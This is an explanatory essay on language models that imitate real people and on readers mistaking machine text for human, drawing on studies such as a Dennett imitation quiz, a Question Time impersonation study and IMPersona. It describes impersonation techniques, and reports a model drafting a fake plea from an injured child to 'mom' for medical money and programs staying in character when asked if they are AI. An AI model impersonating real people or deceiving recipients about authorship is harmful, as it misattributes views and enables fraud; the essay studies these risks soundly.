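# Language models that imitate a person's opinions, and machine text believed to be human

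## What it means for a machine to speak as a particular person

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly choosing the next word from a list of candidates, each with a probability. Chat products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. With the right material, a model can write in the first person as a real person, such as a friend, a columnist or a candidate for office, or as a typical member of a group. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) describes American campaigns that already teach bots to sound like the candidate and exchange text messages with voters. A voter may take such a message for the candidate's own view, or at least for the view of someone on the staff. Both mistakes are misattribution, which means taking a machine-written statement for the view of a particular person or of some human being.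 Misattribution may grow as the imitation improves, but if people also fall for quite poor imitations, quality matters less than it seems.

### Turning a model towards one person

A language model writes one token at a time, and a token may be only part of a word. At each step the model takes in all the text so far, computes a probability for every token it could write next, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. If the text so far is "On the new housing estate, the council should", a model might give "build" a probability of 20% and "refuse" 4%. These probabilities reflect the large body of writing its developers trained it on, rather than any particular person's opinion. Imitation means shifting them towards what one real person, the target, would write.

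The simplest method is prompting, which puts instructions and samples into the model's input. If the input describes a woman who has fought every planning application since 1998, the model is more likely to write "refuse". The samples can be long. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier "digital twins", models that answer as one person would from data about that person. The input for one included two hours of interview transcript, and the input for another included answers to a 500-question survey. A prompt meant to imitate a group can instead supply an invented age, occupation and life story.

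A language model may need only a name to imitate someone who has written a great deal online. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 only a username and a forum on the discussion site Reddit, and asked for two comments in that user's style. They then had the same model guess who wrote them. The model had both reported familiarity with the user and recognised the user's real comments for 166 accounts, and it named the user from at least one imitation for 74 of these (45%). It named none of the 149 accounts that it neither rated familiar nor recognised. The study shows that models can pick up a writer's habits in training, but no human judged the comments, so it doesn't show whether readers would believe the user wrote them.

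In retrieval, software searches the target's past texts for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. In fine-tuning, developers continue the model's training on the target's texts, which changes the numbers inside the model rather than its input. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, tried both on one volunteer's private messages, which numbered 72,652 and spanned about ten years. Their retrieval system fetched up to five stored passages close in meaning to the question. For fine-tuning, they trained only a small set of added weights, because retraining the whole model on the messages made it substantially worse.

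Fine-tuning helped most in everyday chat, where brevity and tone matter, while retrieval helped more with questions about opinions and preferences. When the researchers asked about favourite films, the fine-tuned model gave a short reply in the volunteer's manner, naming mysteries and science fiction. The version with retrieval alone named action and fantasy, with *The Lord of the Rings* as its example, in less distinctive wording. The version that combined both methods named science fiction and *Interstellar*. These answers disagree, and a specific detail can make a reply sound more like a person without making it a more accurate account of that person's views.

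### Opinion, style and belief

*TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a set of standard tests for digital twins, similarly separates what a person says (opinions, memory and reasoning) from how the person says it (vocabulary, tone and sentence structure). Opinion fidelity is how closely the positions a model states match those the target actually holds. Style fidelity is how closely its wording matches the target's way of writing. Perceived authenticity is how far readers believe a text came from the target, or from any human, and it depends on the readers as much as on the text.

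Suppose a town councillor, Maria Keller, opposes a bypass and writes in curt sentences. One model imitates her style in three curt sentences, but supports the bypass. Another argues against the bypass, as she would, but in a long, courteous paragraph. Readers who have never met Keller may believe she wrote both, while her colleagues may believe she wrote neither. Her colleagues may also reject a long, courteous letter that Keller wrote herself when she had more time.

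Readers can mistakenly believe that Keller wrote the text, or only that some human did. Someone might rightly doubt that she wrote the courteous paragraph but credit it to her assistant. The two mistakes also cause different harms, since believing that Keller wrote it gives her a position she may not hold, while believing that some resident wrote it adds a person to the debate who doesn't exist.

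Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, measured whether people believed they were talking to a human, without naming a particular person for the program to imitate. Interrogators chatted for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then chose which was the human. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was chosen as the human in 36% of its games when it had only a minimal instruction to convince the interrogator that it was human. When the researchers also told it to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang, it was chosen in 73%. Showing that a *particular* person wrote something takes other evidence. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, separates the two questions because a text can look thoroughly human and still not be the work of the person whose name is on it.

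### Why better imitation might fool more readers

The argument that it does uses Bayes' rule. Before reading a text, a reader has some expectation of how many such texts humans write for each one a machine writes. This ratio is the prior odds. The wording is evidence, and its strength is measured by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a human would produce that wording divided by the probability that a machine would. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the posterior odds, which are the odds the reader should hold after reading.

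$$\frac{P(\text{human}\mid\text{text})}{P(\text{machine}\mid\text{text})}=\frac{P(\text{human})}{P(\text{machine})}\times\frac{P(\text{text}\mid\text{human})}{P(\text{text}\mid\text{machine})}$$

Suppose a reader expects nine human texts for each machine text, then sees a phrase that is ten times more common in machine text. The odds of a human author fall from 9:1 to 0.9:1, a probability of 47%. If models improve until they use the phrase as often as people do, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the odds stay at 9:1 and the reader remains 90% confident that the author is human.

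Starting odds of nine to one in favor of a human author are plausible. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) reports that by 2026 over 15% of motions in the UK parliament and over 9% in the Swedish one contained at least one AI-generated paragraph. Those shares correspond to odds of a little under six to one and about ten to one. Desai and colleagues cite a higher estimate for the web, that 31.1% of the tokens in quality-filtered text from August 2026 were AI-generated, or about 2.2 human tokens for each machine one. If whole texts divided the same way, the suspicious phrase would lower the chance of a human author to 18%, and a phrase that machines and people used equally would leave it at 69%.

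As imitation improves, readers learn less from the words about who wrote them and rely on context, such as the account, the letterhead, or the name at the bottom. If humans write nine in ten of these texts, a reader who remains 90% confident that a human wrote each one is well calibrated, but is just as confident about the texts a machine wrote.

With a named target, the hypotheses change to "Keller wrote this" and "someone or something else did". The prior now depends mostly on the name, because most letters with Keller's signature do come from Keller. Her style and opinions affect the likelihood ratio only for readers who know them. For a stranger, the ratio may be close to 1 even if the imitation is bad, in which case improving the imitation changes very little.

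In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), Sadasivan and colleagues formalized the claim that the evidence in the text runs out as machine writing approaches human writing. They used total variation, a distance between two sources of text that is 0 when they produce every text equally often and 1 when no text could come from both. If both sources are equally likely beforehand, the best possible detector has an average error of half of one minus that distance, so its accuracy approaches that of a coin toss as the distance shrinks. A standard objection, which Chakraborty and colleagues made in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023), is that as long as any difference remains, enough samples will reveal it. For example, if a text shows ten independent habits that are each twice as common in machine text, the combined ratio is 1,024 to 1 against a human author,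 which far outweighs prior odds of nine to one in favor of one. An imitation therefore has to be close in nearly every respect if the text is long, but much less close in a two-line comment.

Machine-written text still contains evidence of its origin. Desai and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully machine-written texts and wrongly flagged 0.01% of human-written English ones. But misattribution depends on the evidence a reader notices, which can be far less than the text contains.

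In November 2026, an image circulated widely of an "open letter" in which Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, appeared to apologise to Elon Musk. *Gina Hinojosa Did NOT Apologize To Elon Musk In 'Open Letter'* (2026), a fact check by Lead Stories, concluded that the image was probably AI-made and found no established news report of such a letter. Hinojosa's name evidently helped the letter spread even though it misspelled the word "governor", but we can't tell from its wide circulation how many people believed it.

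In the games that Jones and Bergen ran, by contrast, neither player had a famous name, and changing the persona alone doubled the model's success. With the new persona, the model won 73% of its games, more than the 50% that guessing would give, so interrogators were treating its manner as positive evidence of a human. Even ELIZA, a crude rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, won 23% of its games. The quality of an imitation clearly matters when readers have only the conversation to judge by, but it is much less clear whether it still matters once a trusted name is attached.

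### Doubt about real statements

The same calculation applies to genuine texts. If readers can find no difference in the wording, they can also be only 90% sure that Keller's real letter is hers, and only 50% sure if machine texts become as common as human ones. She can then disown a letter she did write. The legal scholars Chesney and Citron called this advantage the "liar's dividend" in 2019. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) applies the idea to international criminal trials, where a commander confronted with a recording of an unlawful order might claim that someone had cloned the voice.

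*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the dividend as an inference of the kind above, in which a denial is credible in proportion to how common people think fabrication is. Signed records of a file's origin would protect the files that carry them but make the rest less credible. If there are nine genuine recordings for each fake, and six of the nine are signed, only three genuine recordings per fake remain unsigned. The chance that an unsigned recording is fake therefore rises from 10% to 25%.

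*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) reports five survey experiments in which over 15,000 American adults responded to real political scandals. Politicians who falsely called the story misinformation kept more support than those who stayed silent or apologised. The tactic worked against written reports but largely failed against video. Schiff and colleagues did not find that such denials lowered general trust in the media.

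People who dismiss real recordings as fake are not always believed. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines a Sudanese public figure who claimed that an authentic recording was AI-generated. Most commenters rejected the excuse, pointing to insider jokes and local jargon that they thought no machine could produce at the time. A few said the speaker was too unimportant for anyone to fake. The argument from jokes and jargon gets weaker as models improve.

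Suspicion can also fall on people who have denied nothing. In May 2026, a writer was accused of using AI for a story entered in the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. Desai and colleagues recount that the writer was cleared of misconduct and the story later won the overall prize.

### Dennett's counterfeit people

The best-known statement of the general worry is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's May 2023 essay in *The Atlantic*. Dennett called AI systems that pass for people "counterfeit people", by analogy with counterfeit money, and wanted the law to ban making them and passing them along. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, a post on a philosophy news site, quotes the essay at length. Dennett expected enormous damage to human trust even if people learned to expose the fakes, and feared that whoever controlled the fakes could steer voters into consenting to their own subjugation. He proposed a watermark,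 meaning a hidden mark that software can detect, and heavy penalties for removing it.

The blog Philosophical Disquisitions points out that a counterfeit person may or may not have a real original, so Dennett's complaint covers both kinds of misattribution. The blog also suggests that some of his unease may have come from a model that other researchers had trained on his writings. Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, called Dennett's essay alarmist and noted that it amplified concerns the historian Yuval Noah Harari had already raised in *The Economist*.

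Several commenters at Daily Nous thought that Dennett's own philosophy undercut the complaint. Dennett had long held that a system has beliefs to the extent that treating it as having them helps to predict what it does. The commenters questioned what would be counterfeit about a chatbot for which this works. Others answered that Dennett never equated having beliefs with being a person, and that one can credit a machine with beliefs and still forbid it to pose as human. That answer seems right. Misattribution is an even simpler matter, because whatever goes on inside the model, Keller did not write the letter.

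Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues wrote *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) six months before Dennett's essay. The team, mostly at DeepMind, trained a model to read the written opinions of a small group and draft a statement that the group could endorse. In one sample, on whether to lower speed limits, the draft began "We believe that speed limits are currently appropriate," although one of the three participants clearly wanted lower limits. The paper's discussion of wider impacts covers this problem, warning that someone could present a consensus as unanimous and misrepresent the minority. It also lists persuasion and factual error, but does not mention impersonation, or readers taking the machine's "we" for people's own words.

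Later papers vary in how they treat misuse. Jones and Bergen cite Dennett and warn of social engineering and misinformation, and Desai and colleagues say that what a model has memorised about an author could be used for impersonation. Guo and colleagues, who imitated a single volunteer using a decade of private messages, name no misuse. Wellyanto and colleagues discuss identity and privacy, but they also list, as one of the attractions of a personal model, an assistant that answers your email as you would, "with recipients none the wiser".

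## Machine answers attributed to a philosopher and to 112 British public figures

Two experiments tested whether recipients would notice the imitation. In the first, judges tried to pick out Daniel Dennett's own words from among machine answers written in his name. In the second, first reported in July 2024, a cross-section of the British public rated replies attributed to guests on a television debate programme, without being told that a machine had written some of them. Across the two experiments, readers ranged from specialists in Dennett's work to people who hardly knew the speaker, so comparing them gives some idea of how much knowing the imitated person protects a reader from being fooled.

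### Ten questions for Dennett and his imitation

In 2022, with Dennett's permission, the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel, Anna Strasser and Matthew Crosby fine-tuned OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 on most of his writings. In Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*, Strasser said that it was wrong to build a replica of someone without asking, and that the team had agreed not to publish any of the model's text without Dennett's consent. Crosby later left the project and Schwitzgebel's son David joined it. Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser reported the full results in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023).

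Dennett wrote a paragraph in reply to each of ten questions, on subjects such as consciousness, God and free will. The team then typed the same question into the model after the label "Interviewer", added the label "Dennett", and let the model continue. According to Schwitzgebel's blog post *Results* (2022), if Dennett had used 60 words, for example, the team cut the machine's text at the first full stop after its 55th word. They threw out any text that ended sooner or contained either label, which removed about a third, and kept the first four remaining for each question, regardless of quality. If they had chosen the best four out of fifty, the experiment would partly have tested their own ability to recognise Dennett's style. The team also made all quotation marks and dashes uniform so that typography would not reveal which answers were Dennett's. Schwitzgebel later found that he had cut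 three of the 40 texts at the wrong place, but leaving out the three affected questions would have made no real difference to the results.

Each judge therefore saw five answers to a question and had to say which was Dennett's. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Of the 425 participants, 25 were experts on Dennett's work whom Dennett or Strasser had contacted, and 302 followed a link from Schwitzgebel's blog. The other 98 had college degrees and came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. These 98 answered only five questions. The researchers told them that the author was "a well known philosopher", without naming him, and offered an extra dollar for getting three right.

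Schwitzgebel and Strasser had expected the experts to be right at least 80% of the time, but the experts were right 51% of the time. One expert got nine questions right, and nobody got ten. The blog's readers did almost as well as the experts, at 48%, but 57% of these readers reported a graduate degree in philosophy and 64% had read more than 100 pages of Dennett. The Prolific participants averaged 1.2 right answers out of five, or 24%, little better than guessing.

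Even the 51% includes some lucky guesses. Suppose that an expert either recognises Dennett's answer or picks one of the five at random. If $k$ is the share of questions on which the expert recognises it, then

$$k + 0.2\,(1-k) = 0.51,$$

which makes $k$ about 39%. By the same reckoning, the expected 80% would have meant recognising Dennett three times in four, and the Prolific participants recognised the unnamed philosopher one time in twenty.

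However, choosing among five answers is hard, because Dennett's had to beat the best of four imitations, and the best of four can be good even when most are poor. The experts also rated every answer from 1 to 5 for how much it resembled something Dennett might say. They gave his own answers 3.5 on average and the machine's 2.3, so they did see a difference. A standard model of such choices assumes that the judge forms an impression of how Dennett-like each answer is, with the same amount of random error for every answer. Under that model, someone who is right 51% of the time with five answers would be right about 77% of the time with two. One of the blog's readers commented that the experts might have done barely better than chance if a person had picked out the machine's best answers beforehand.

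Some people who heard the early results wondered whether the model was repeating sentences from Dennett's books. Schwitzgebel's follow-up post, *GPT-3 Can Talk Like the Philosopher Daniel Dennett Without Parroting His Words* (2022), describes two checks showing that it was writing new sentences in his style. The plagiarism checker Turnitin found a 5% overlap between the machine's answers and its comparison texts, where anything under 10% to 15% is normal for original work, and it matched no passage to the training material. A direct search found five strings of seven or more words that also occurred in Dennett's writings, and sixteen more of six words. These were book titles and stock phrases such as "there is no such thing as a".

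### Where the experts went wrong

The experts did worst on the question of whether we could ever build a robot that has beliefs. Five of the 25 found Dennett's answer, the number expected from guessing. He had written that existing machines store truths and generate new ones but have no beliefs, since they are not autonomous agents, and that the best way to make a robot with beliefs was still the old-fashioned one, to "have a baby". Eleven experts chose a machine answer that contradicted his, according to which some robots already have beliefs and desires, with the work of the roboticist Rodney Brooks as the example. Eight chose another machine answer, which treated a computer's inner representations as a kind of fiction.

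They had a good reason for this, because Dennett's usual test for beliefs is whether crediting a system with them helps to predict it, and by that test even a chess program has modest beliefs. Dennett also often cited Brooks. He later told Schwitzgebel that he wished he had added a sentence to his answer, because he does regard chess computers as agents, though very limited ones. The machine's answer was arguably closer to his published position than his own was. It is hard to judge how faithfully a model reproduces someone's opinions by comparing it with a single statement, because people sometimes put their own views badly or exaggerate them for a joke.

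The experts' mistake about free will was milder, because they misidentified the author but got his general position about right. Dennett had replied that anyone who asks whether we have free will can already ask for reasons and weigh them, and that we would have to institutionalise a person who lost that ability. Eleven experts preferred a machine answer that began by distinguishing types of freedom, such as freedom from physical constraint. Compatibilists, who hold that we can have free will even if earlier causes determine everything we do, often draw this distinction, and Dennett was one of the best known of them. Another machine answer to the same question contained the false claim that Dennett's book *Freedom Evolves* would appear next year. One of the blog's readers noticed that it had appeared in 2003.

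Dennett's humour divided the people who took the test. One commenter thought the line about having a baby looked "tacked on by a computer glitch". Another found it delightfully clever and got the question right because of it. A reader familiar with GPT-3's output mistook Dennett's remark about institutionalising people for one of the program's typical digressions, and so judged his answer to be machine-written. Another reader did better towards the end after noticing that Dennett calls people he knows by their first names, while the model used surnames. That reader thought the model did so because it had learned from his books.

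Dennett told Vice that most of the machine's answers were "pretty good", that a few were nonsense or plainly missed his views, and that a few of the best said "something I would sign on to without further ado". His verdict is the closest the experiment comes to measuring how faithfully the machine reproduced his opinions. He also called GPT-3 "a sort of automatic plagiarist" and wanted the law to forbid some uses of such systems, and he took that demand much further in his 2023 essay on counterfeit people.

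### Why one answer is easier to fake than a conversation

Schwitzgebel stressed in *Results* that this was not a Turing test. He had no doubt that the experts would soon have identified GPT-3 if they could have talked to it at length. Its answers about robots, for example, contradict each other. In one, "Dennett" thinks a robot with beliefs would be very difficult to build and doesn't know of anybody working on it. In another, he says that some existing robots have beliefs. Either answer could pass as Dennett's when read alone, but a person who received both from the same correspondent would know that something was wrong.

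In a conversation, the judge can keep looking for such a contradiction for as long as there is time for questions. The judge can ask for an example, return to a subject ten minutes later, or bring up a dinner that the real person would remember. Each reply adds evidence about the author, whereas the reader of a single paragraph has only that paragraph to judge by. If it only states a view common among compatibilists, it gives the reader little evidence of who wrote it.

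Talking with a machine is a less reliable way to detect it than it was in 2022, as GPT-4.5's success with Jones and Bergen's interrogators shows. But those interrogators only had to decide which of two strangers was human. They weren't questioning a supposed Dennett about his own books, so Schwitzgebel's prediction may well still hold for experts. It is less reassuring for everyone else, because most of what the public reads from a politician or a philosopher is a quotation or a short post, with no chance to ask questions.

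### What the British public made of *Question Time*

On the BBC's *Question Time*, a panel of guests answers questions from a studio audience. *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2026) uses 520 answers by 112 panellists to 119 audience questions, taken from transcripts of 30 episodes from 2020 and 2021. About half of the panellists were politicians, and the rest included business people, journalists, doctors and writers.

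For each real answer, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo write an imitation, without fine-tuning the model or showing it anything the panellist had said. Its standing instructions described it as an expert at mimicking people in debates and asked for about 200 words in a conversational tone, without the speaker's name. The researchers then gave it the audience question and the first paragraph of the panellist's Wikipedia article, which typically covers a person's career, party and offices. They checked the answers for refusals and mentions of the speaker's name or of a language model, found none, and used every answer. Imitating Dennett had required most of his writings, but these imitations needed only one public paragraph about each person, plus whatever the model had learned about them in training.

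The researchers recruited a representative sample of 948 British adults through Prolific in June 2024, during a general election campaign. The participants knew the material came from *Question Time* and had no reason to think any of it was invented. Each participant judged eight answers, and every answer had at least two judges.

The researchers randomly divided the participants into three groups. The first group saw a question, the speaker's name and either the real answer or the machine's, and rated how authentic, relevant and coherent the answer was. The second compared the real and machine answers side by side. The third saw single answers with the speaker's Wikipedia paragraph, and said how far they agreed that the answer came from the person described. For this third group, the researchers also put some real answers under the name and biography of a different, randomly chosen panellist.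 Without this control, high ratings might only have meant that people believe any answer with a name on it.

All ratings ran from −2 to 2, with 0 as neutral. The averages come from an earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2024), and the effect sizes come from the 2026 article.

| Statement rated | Real answer | Machine answer | Effect size *r* |
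|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is authentic (name shown) | 0.47 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| The answer is relevant (name shown) | 0.22 | 1.18 | 0.82 |
| The answer is coherent (name shown) | 0.15 | 1.13 | 0.84 |
| The answer came from this speaker (name and biography shown) | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.25 |

To calculate *r*, the researchers took the difference in rating between each real answer and the machine answer it was compared with, then ranked these differences by size. An *r* of 0 means the ranks in the two directions add up to the same total, and an *r* of 1 means every difference favours the machine. At 0.55, differences in the machine's favour make up about 78% of the sum of the ranks. At 0.25, they make up about 63%, a modest lead.

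The people who saw both answers at once also preferred the machine's, strongly for coherence (0.87) and relevance (0.79) but only slightly for authenticity (0.28). In 1,040 comparisons, they judged the machine's answer more authentic 487 times and the real one 348 times, with 205 ties. They therefore chose the machine's answer as more authentic in 47% of comparisons, a little less than the "more than half" reported in 404 Media's *Scientists Asked AI to Impersonate 112 Public Figures*.

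Real answers under the wrong name averaged 0.09, clearly below both the real answers under the right name (*r* = 0.39) and the machine's (*r* = 0.59). Participants were evidently using what they knew of the speaker, or what they had just read in the biography, but not very effectively. The average was still on the believing side of neutral, so on the whole they did not reject answers that belonged to somebody else. The two people who judged the same answer in this group also often disagreed, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement.

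### Live speech against composed prose

There are several reasons to doubt that a machine is better at being a politician than the politician is, as the title of the 2026 article literally implies. The main one is that the machine's answers and the politicians' answers were different kinds of text. The panellists spoke without a script in front of an audience and television cameras, and participants read transcripts of what they said, whereas the model composed tidy paragraphs. Herbold acknowledged to 404 Media that the comparison was "a bit unfair" in this respect, and that the team had expected the machine to do somewhat better on coherence.

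Readers who find a transcript muddled may well rate it as less authentic too. Participants in the single-answer group rated only whether the response "is authentic", which they could have taken to mean that the speaker sounds sincere. Another group rated whether the answer came from the person described, and there the machine's lead fell from 0.48 points to 0.19. We can't be sure that the wording caused the drop, because this second group also saw the biographies. But the researchers had given the model the same biographies to write from, so seeing them ought, if anything, to have made its answers look more fitting.

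Herbold and colleagues concluded that neither the length of the answers nor spelling errors could explain the ratings. They could not test how the panellists would have done with time to write. The study would have been more informative about authenticity if an editor had first tidied the real answers, or if the machine's answers had been compared with the panellists' newspaper columns.

The Dennett experiment comes closer to such a test, because it compared written answers of similar length. The experts, who knew Dennett's work, chose his answer 51% of the time and any particular machine answer about 12% of the time. Even the Prolific participants did not prefer the machine answers. GPT-3 was a much weaker model than GPT-4 Turbo, which may explain some of the difference between the two studies' results. Still, machine answers probably seem more authentic than real ones only when prose is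 compared with live speech, and there is little reason to expect the same result with letters or essays.

The judges' tasks differed too. Everyone who took the Dennett quiz knew that four of the five answers were fake and tried to pick the real one. The *Question Time* participants believed they were reading genuine contributions and judged how plausible each one was. Herbold recalled that only one or two people said afterwards that they had guessed, but the article counts seven comments, out of 248, from people who had become suspicious because the contributions were unusually coherent.

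The raters could have found clues if they had been looking. The panellists used expressions like "I think" about five times as often per sentence as the model did. The model repeated 56% of the words in the question, on average, while the panellists repeated 20%, and it used about twice as many abstract nouns made from verbs and adjectives. An existing AI-text detector sorted the answers into real and machine-written with 89% accuracy. The ratings therefore show what people believe when they have no reason to be suspicious, which is how most of us read quotations in a news feed. They don't show that people are unable to tell such texts apart.

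Herbold was surprised by the authenticity ratings because the speakers were guests on one of the biggest shows in the country, but few participants said they knew much about them. Restricting the ratings to people who were at least somewhat familiar with the speaker left 48 of the 520 real answers, along with 60 machine answers and 62 under the wrong name. The averages were in the same order as before, at 0.49 for real answers, 0.80 for machine answers and 0.15 for those under the wrong name, but the numbers were too small to establish a difference between real and machine answers. The study therefore mostly covers judgments of speakers the participants barely knew. It provides little evidence about people who follow a politician closely, and none about those who know the target personally.

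Both models are now old. A current model would presumably have fewer verbal habits that give it away and know more about a politician's record, so the scores don't show how well machines can imitate people today. The models' age matters much less for judging how bad an imitation can be and still succeed. GPT-4 Turbo worked from a paragraph of biography and wrote in a style measurably different from the speakers', but participants were still inclined to believe it.

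### Positions the speakers had not taken

The participants who saw both answers also said whether the two were similar in content. They judged that 255 of the 520 machine answers (49%) differed from what the panellist had said and that about a third were similar. Two answers can differ in content and still agree, for instance by giving different reasons for the same policy. Herbold and colleagues therefore read a random 50 of the 255 pairs themselves.

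In 21 of the 50 pairs, the two answers differed only in how they argued their case. In 13, both answered the question but took different stances. If the sample is typical, about 13% of all 520 machine answers took a different stance from the panellist's, though with only 50 pairs the true figure could easily be anywhere from 8% to 19%. In 14 pairs only the machine answered the question, and in the remaining two only the panellist did.

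Those 14 pairs also matter, although the researchers did not count them as differences of stance, because giving a politician an opinion they deliberately avoided stating can do as much damage as reversing one they hold. For example, if an audience member asks a minister whether taxes should rise, the minister might talk about growth for a minute and a half. A machine that answers "yes, modestly" on the minister's behalf commits the minister to a position they took care not to state.

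In the 2024 version, the machine's answers led in authenticity only where participants judged the two answers to differ in content. In those comparisons, 279 judgements favoured the machine's answer as more authentic and 158 favoured the real one. Where participants judged the content similar, 119 favoured the machine's answer and 126 favoured the real one.

The overall correlation between similarity and authenticity was weak, at −0.16, and Herbold and colleagues saw no notable pattern in it, so it does not show that getting someone's views wrong makes an impersonation more convincing. Evasive panellists may account for much of the correlation, since an answer that dodges the question will differ from one that addresses it and will probably also strike readers as less genuine. But if readers had been comparing each answer with the speaker's actual views, they should have found the machine's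 answers less authentic when those answers departed from these views, and they did not. Readers accepted positions that the speaker had not taken, and their belief did not depend on how closely an answer matched the speaker's opinions.

Readers seem to have judged an answer by whether it was typical of such a person. Someone who knows that a panellist is a Conservative MP and a former banker can judge whether an answer sounds right for someone with that background, and so can spot some of the answers attributed to the wrong person. But if this MP has broken with the party on housing, a model working from the same few facts will tend to give the party line, and the reader will find that more natural than the MP's real answer. The experts on Dennett made a similar mistake when the subject was robots, because they knew his doctrine and the machine's answer fitted it, while his own answer that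 day did not. Knowing more about a target clearly helps, since the experts did better than the Prolific participants, but it can also lead a reader to choose a typical answer over the real one.

The *Question Time* figures are limited evidence that the machine gave panellists false opinions. Each real answer was one statement on one evening, and a machine answer that contradicted it might match something the panellist had said the week before. Schwitzgebel's team asked Dennett which of the machine's answers he would endorse, but no one asked the panellists the same question.

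Annette Hautli-Janisz, who designed the study with Herbold, said in a University of Passau summary that the most troubling answers were those that differed in content from the speaker's own but still seemed authentic, because they open the way to targeted misinformation about what a speaker thinks. The researchers let the model choose its own position, but someone spreading such misinformation would choose the position first and might want an unusual one, such as a Green politician supporting new coal mines. Herbold and colleagues leave it to future work whether readers would believe that. The lower ratings for answers under the wrong name suggest that some readers would doubt a position that is not typical of the speaker.

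## Chat partners imitated before their own friends

Few of the *Question Time* participants knew much about the panellists, and the experts on Dennett specialised in his published work. Friends and relatives also know things like how someone texts and what that person did last summer, and they can ask about them in a conversation. Three experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested machine imitations on friends and relatives. The only one that also tested strangers found friends much harder to fool, but in all three, some friends mistook the machine for the person and some failed to recognise the real person.

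### A stranger can be anyone

In an ordinary Turing test, the machine only has to pass as some human. Interrogators judged GPT-4.5, posing as an introverted young person, to be the human in 73% of its games. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, the journal version of their 2025 paper, Jones and Bergen (2026) explain how a program can be chosen over a real person. Interrogators compare each player with their own idea of how humans and machines talk, and a program may fit their idea of a human better than a real person does. Some chose ELIZA because they thought an AI would never be so rude. Longer conversations did not expose the newer programs. In 15-minute games, interrogators picked GPT-5 with the same persona as the human 59% of the time, and ELIZA 17% of the time.

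An invented persona is also safe from contradiction. If the interrogator asks where the young person grew up, the program can name any town, but a program imitating the interrogator's brother has to name the right one, and in the way the brother would.

Shared knowledge may have helped some players in these games tell the human from the model. Students at the University of California San Diego, who played against fellow students, chose GPT-4.5 with its persona as the human in 69% of games, while participants from Prolific chose it in 76%. The gap was wider for Meta's Llama 3.1, at 45% and 65%. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* suggests that the students could test each other on campus details. But the students did better with almost every line of questioning and were about 18 years younger on average, so shared knowledge is only one possible explanation.

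### Twelve people and 114 acquaintances

*IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, April 2025) tested imitations of 12 particular people. The judges were 114 people who knew them, from acquaintances to close family. Each judge chatted for three minutes with a partner who was either the person or a program, then rated the partner from 1 (definitely AI) to 7 (definitely human). Half of the topics needed little personal knowledge, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, while the rest called for it, such as a favourite holiday. The programs delayed their replies based on the real person's typing speed.

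The most successful program combined fine-tuning with a layered memory. The researchers fine-tuned a small version of Llama 3.1 on each person's private messages. Each training example paired a conversation up to some point with the reply the person actually sent. A full set averaged 13,000 examples and could reach back to 2015. The computing cost less than five dollars.

This kind of training teaches a model how someone writes, but does not reliably teach it facts about the person's life. To supply those facts, a language model first summarised past conversations as short memories. It then merged related memories into a second layer and drew broader themes from that layer to make a third. One theme might be several years of quiz competitions, with memories of particular tournaments underneath. During a chat, a separate model read the list of themes, opened the ones that seemed relevant and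 passed up to seven memories to the fine-tuned model, which wrote the reply.

For comparison, the researchers prompted three larger models without further training, giving them the same layered memory and a sample chat of 15 to 38 messages.

| Chat partner | Chats | Judges took it for the person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted, with memory | 93 | 5.4% |
| OpenAI's o1, prompted, with memory | 90 | 12.5% |
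| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted, with memory | 96 | 25.0% |
| Llama, 500 training examples, with memory | 94 | 25.4% |
| Llama, 4,000 examples, with memory | 111 | 35.1% |
| Llama, full set, no memory | 93 | 42.1% |
| Llama, full set, simple retrieval | 48 | 40.8% |
| Llama, full set, layered memory | 108 | 44.4% |
| The real person | 285 | 70.5% |

The last row shows that judges mistook someone they knew for a machine in three chats out of ten, so the best program's 44% should be compared with 71% rather than 100%. If a judge initially thinks the partner is equally likely to be the friend or the best program, and then decides it is the friend, the chance of being right is 0.705 / (0.705 + 0.444), or 61%. That chance would have been 74% against Claude and 93% against GPT-4o.

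These percentages are not comparable with GPT-4.5's 73%. Jones and Bergen's interrogators had to name one of two partners as human, whereas these judges met one partner at a time and could decide that none of them was human. These judges also had good reason to be suspicious, because they knew the purpose of the study, learned the truth after each chat, and were talking to a program about 72% of the time. In contrast, someone who gets a message from a friend's account expects it to come from that friend. Claude failed to fool these judges three times in four. In the same project, it also wrote a message from an injured child to "mom", asking for help with more than $2,000 in medical bills. No real mother received it, so we don't know whether it would have worked.

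Frequent texting with the person and experience of AI predicted who would spot the programs, but closeness to the person did not. Even siblings had trouble if they seldom texted each other. Knowing how the person writes in a chat apparently helped more than being close to them.

Judges did well when they asked about something current, such as the recent Super Bowl halftime show or where their friend was. A model with web access could now look up the show, but not the friend's location. Asking "Are you AI?" didn't help, because the programs stayed in character.

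### Closer to the friend, or further from a chatbot

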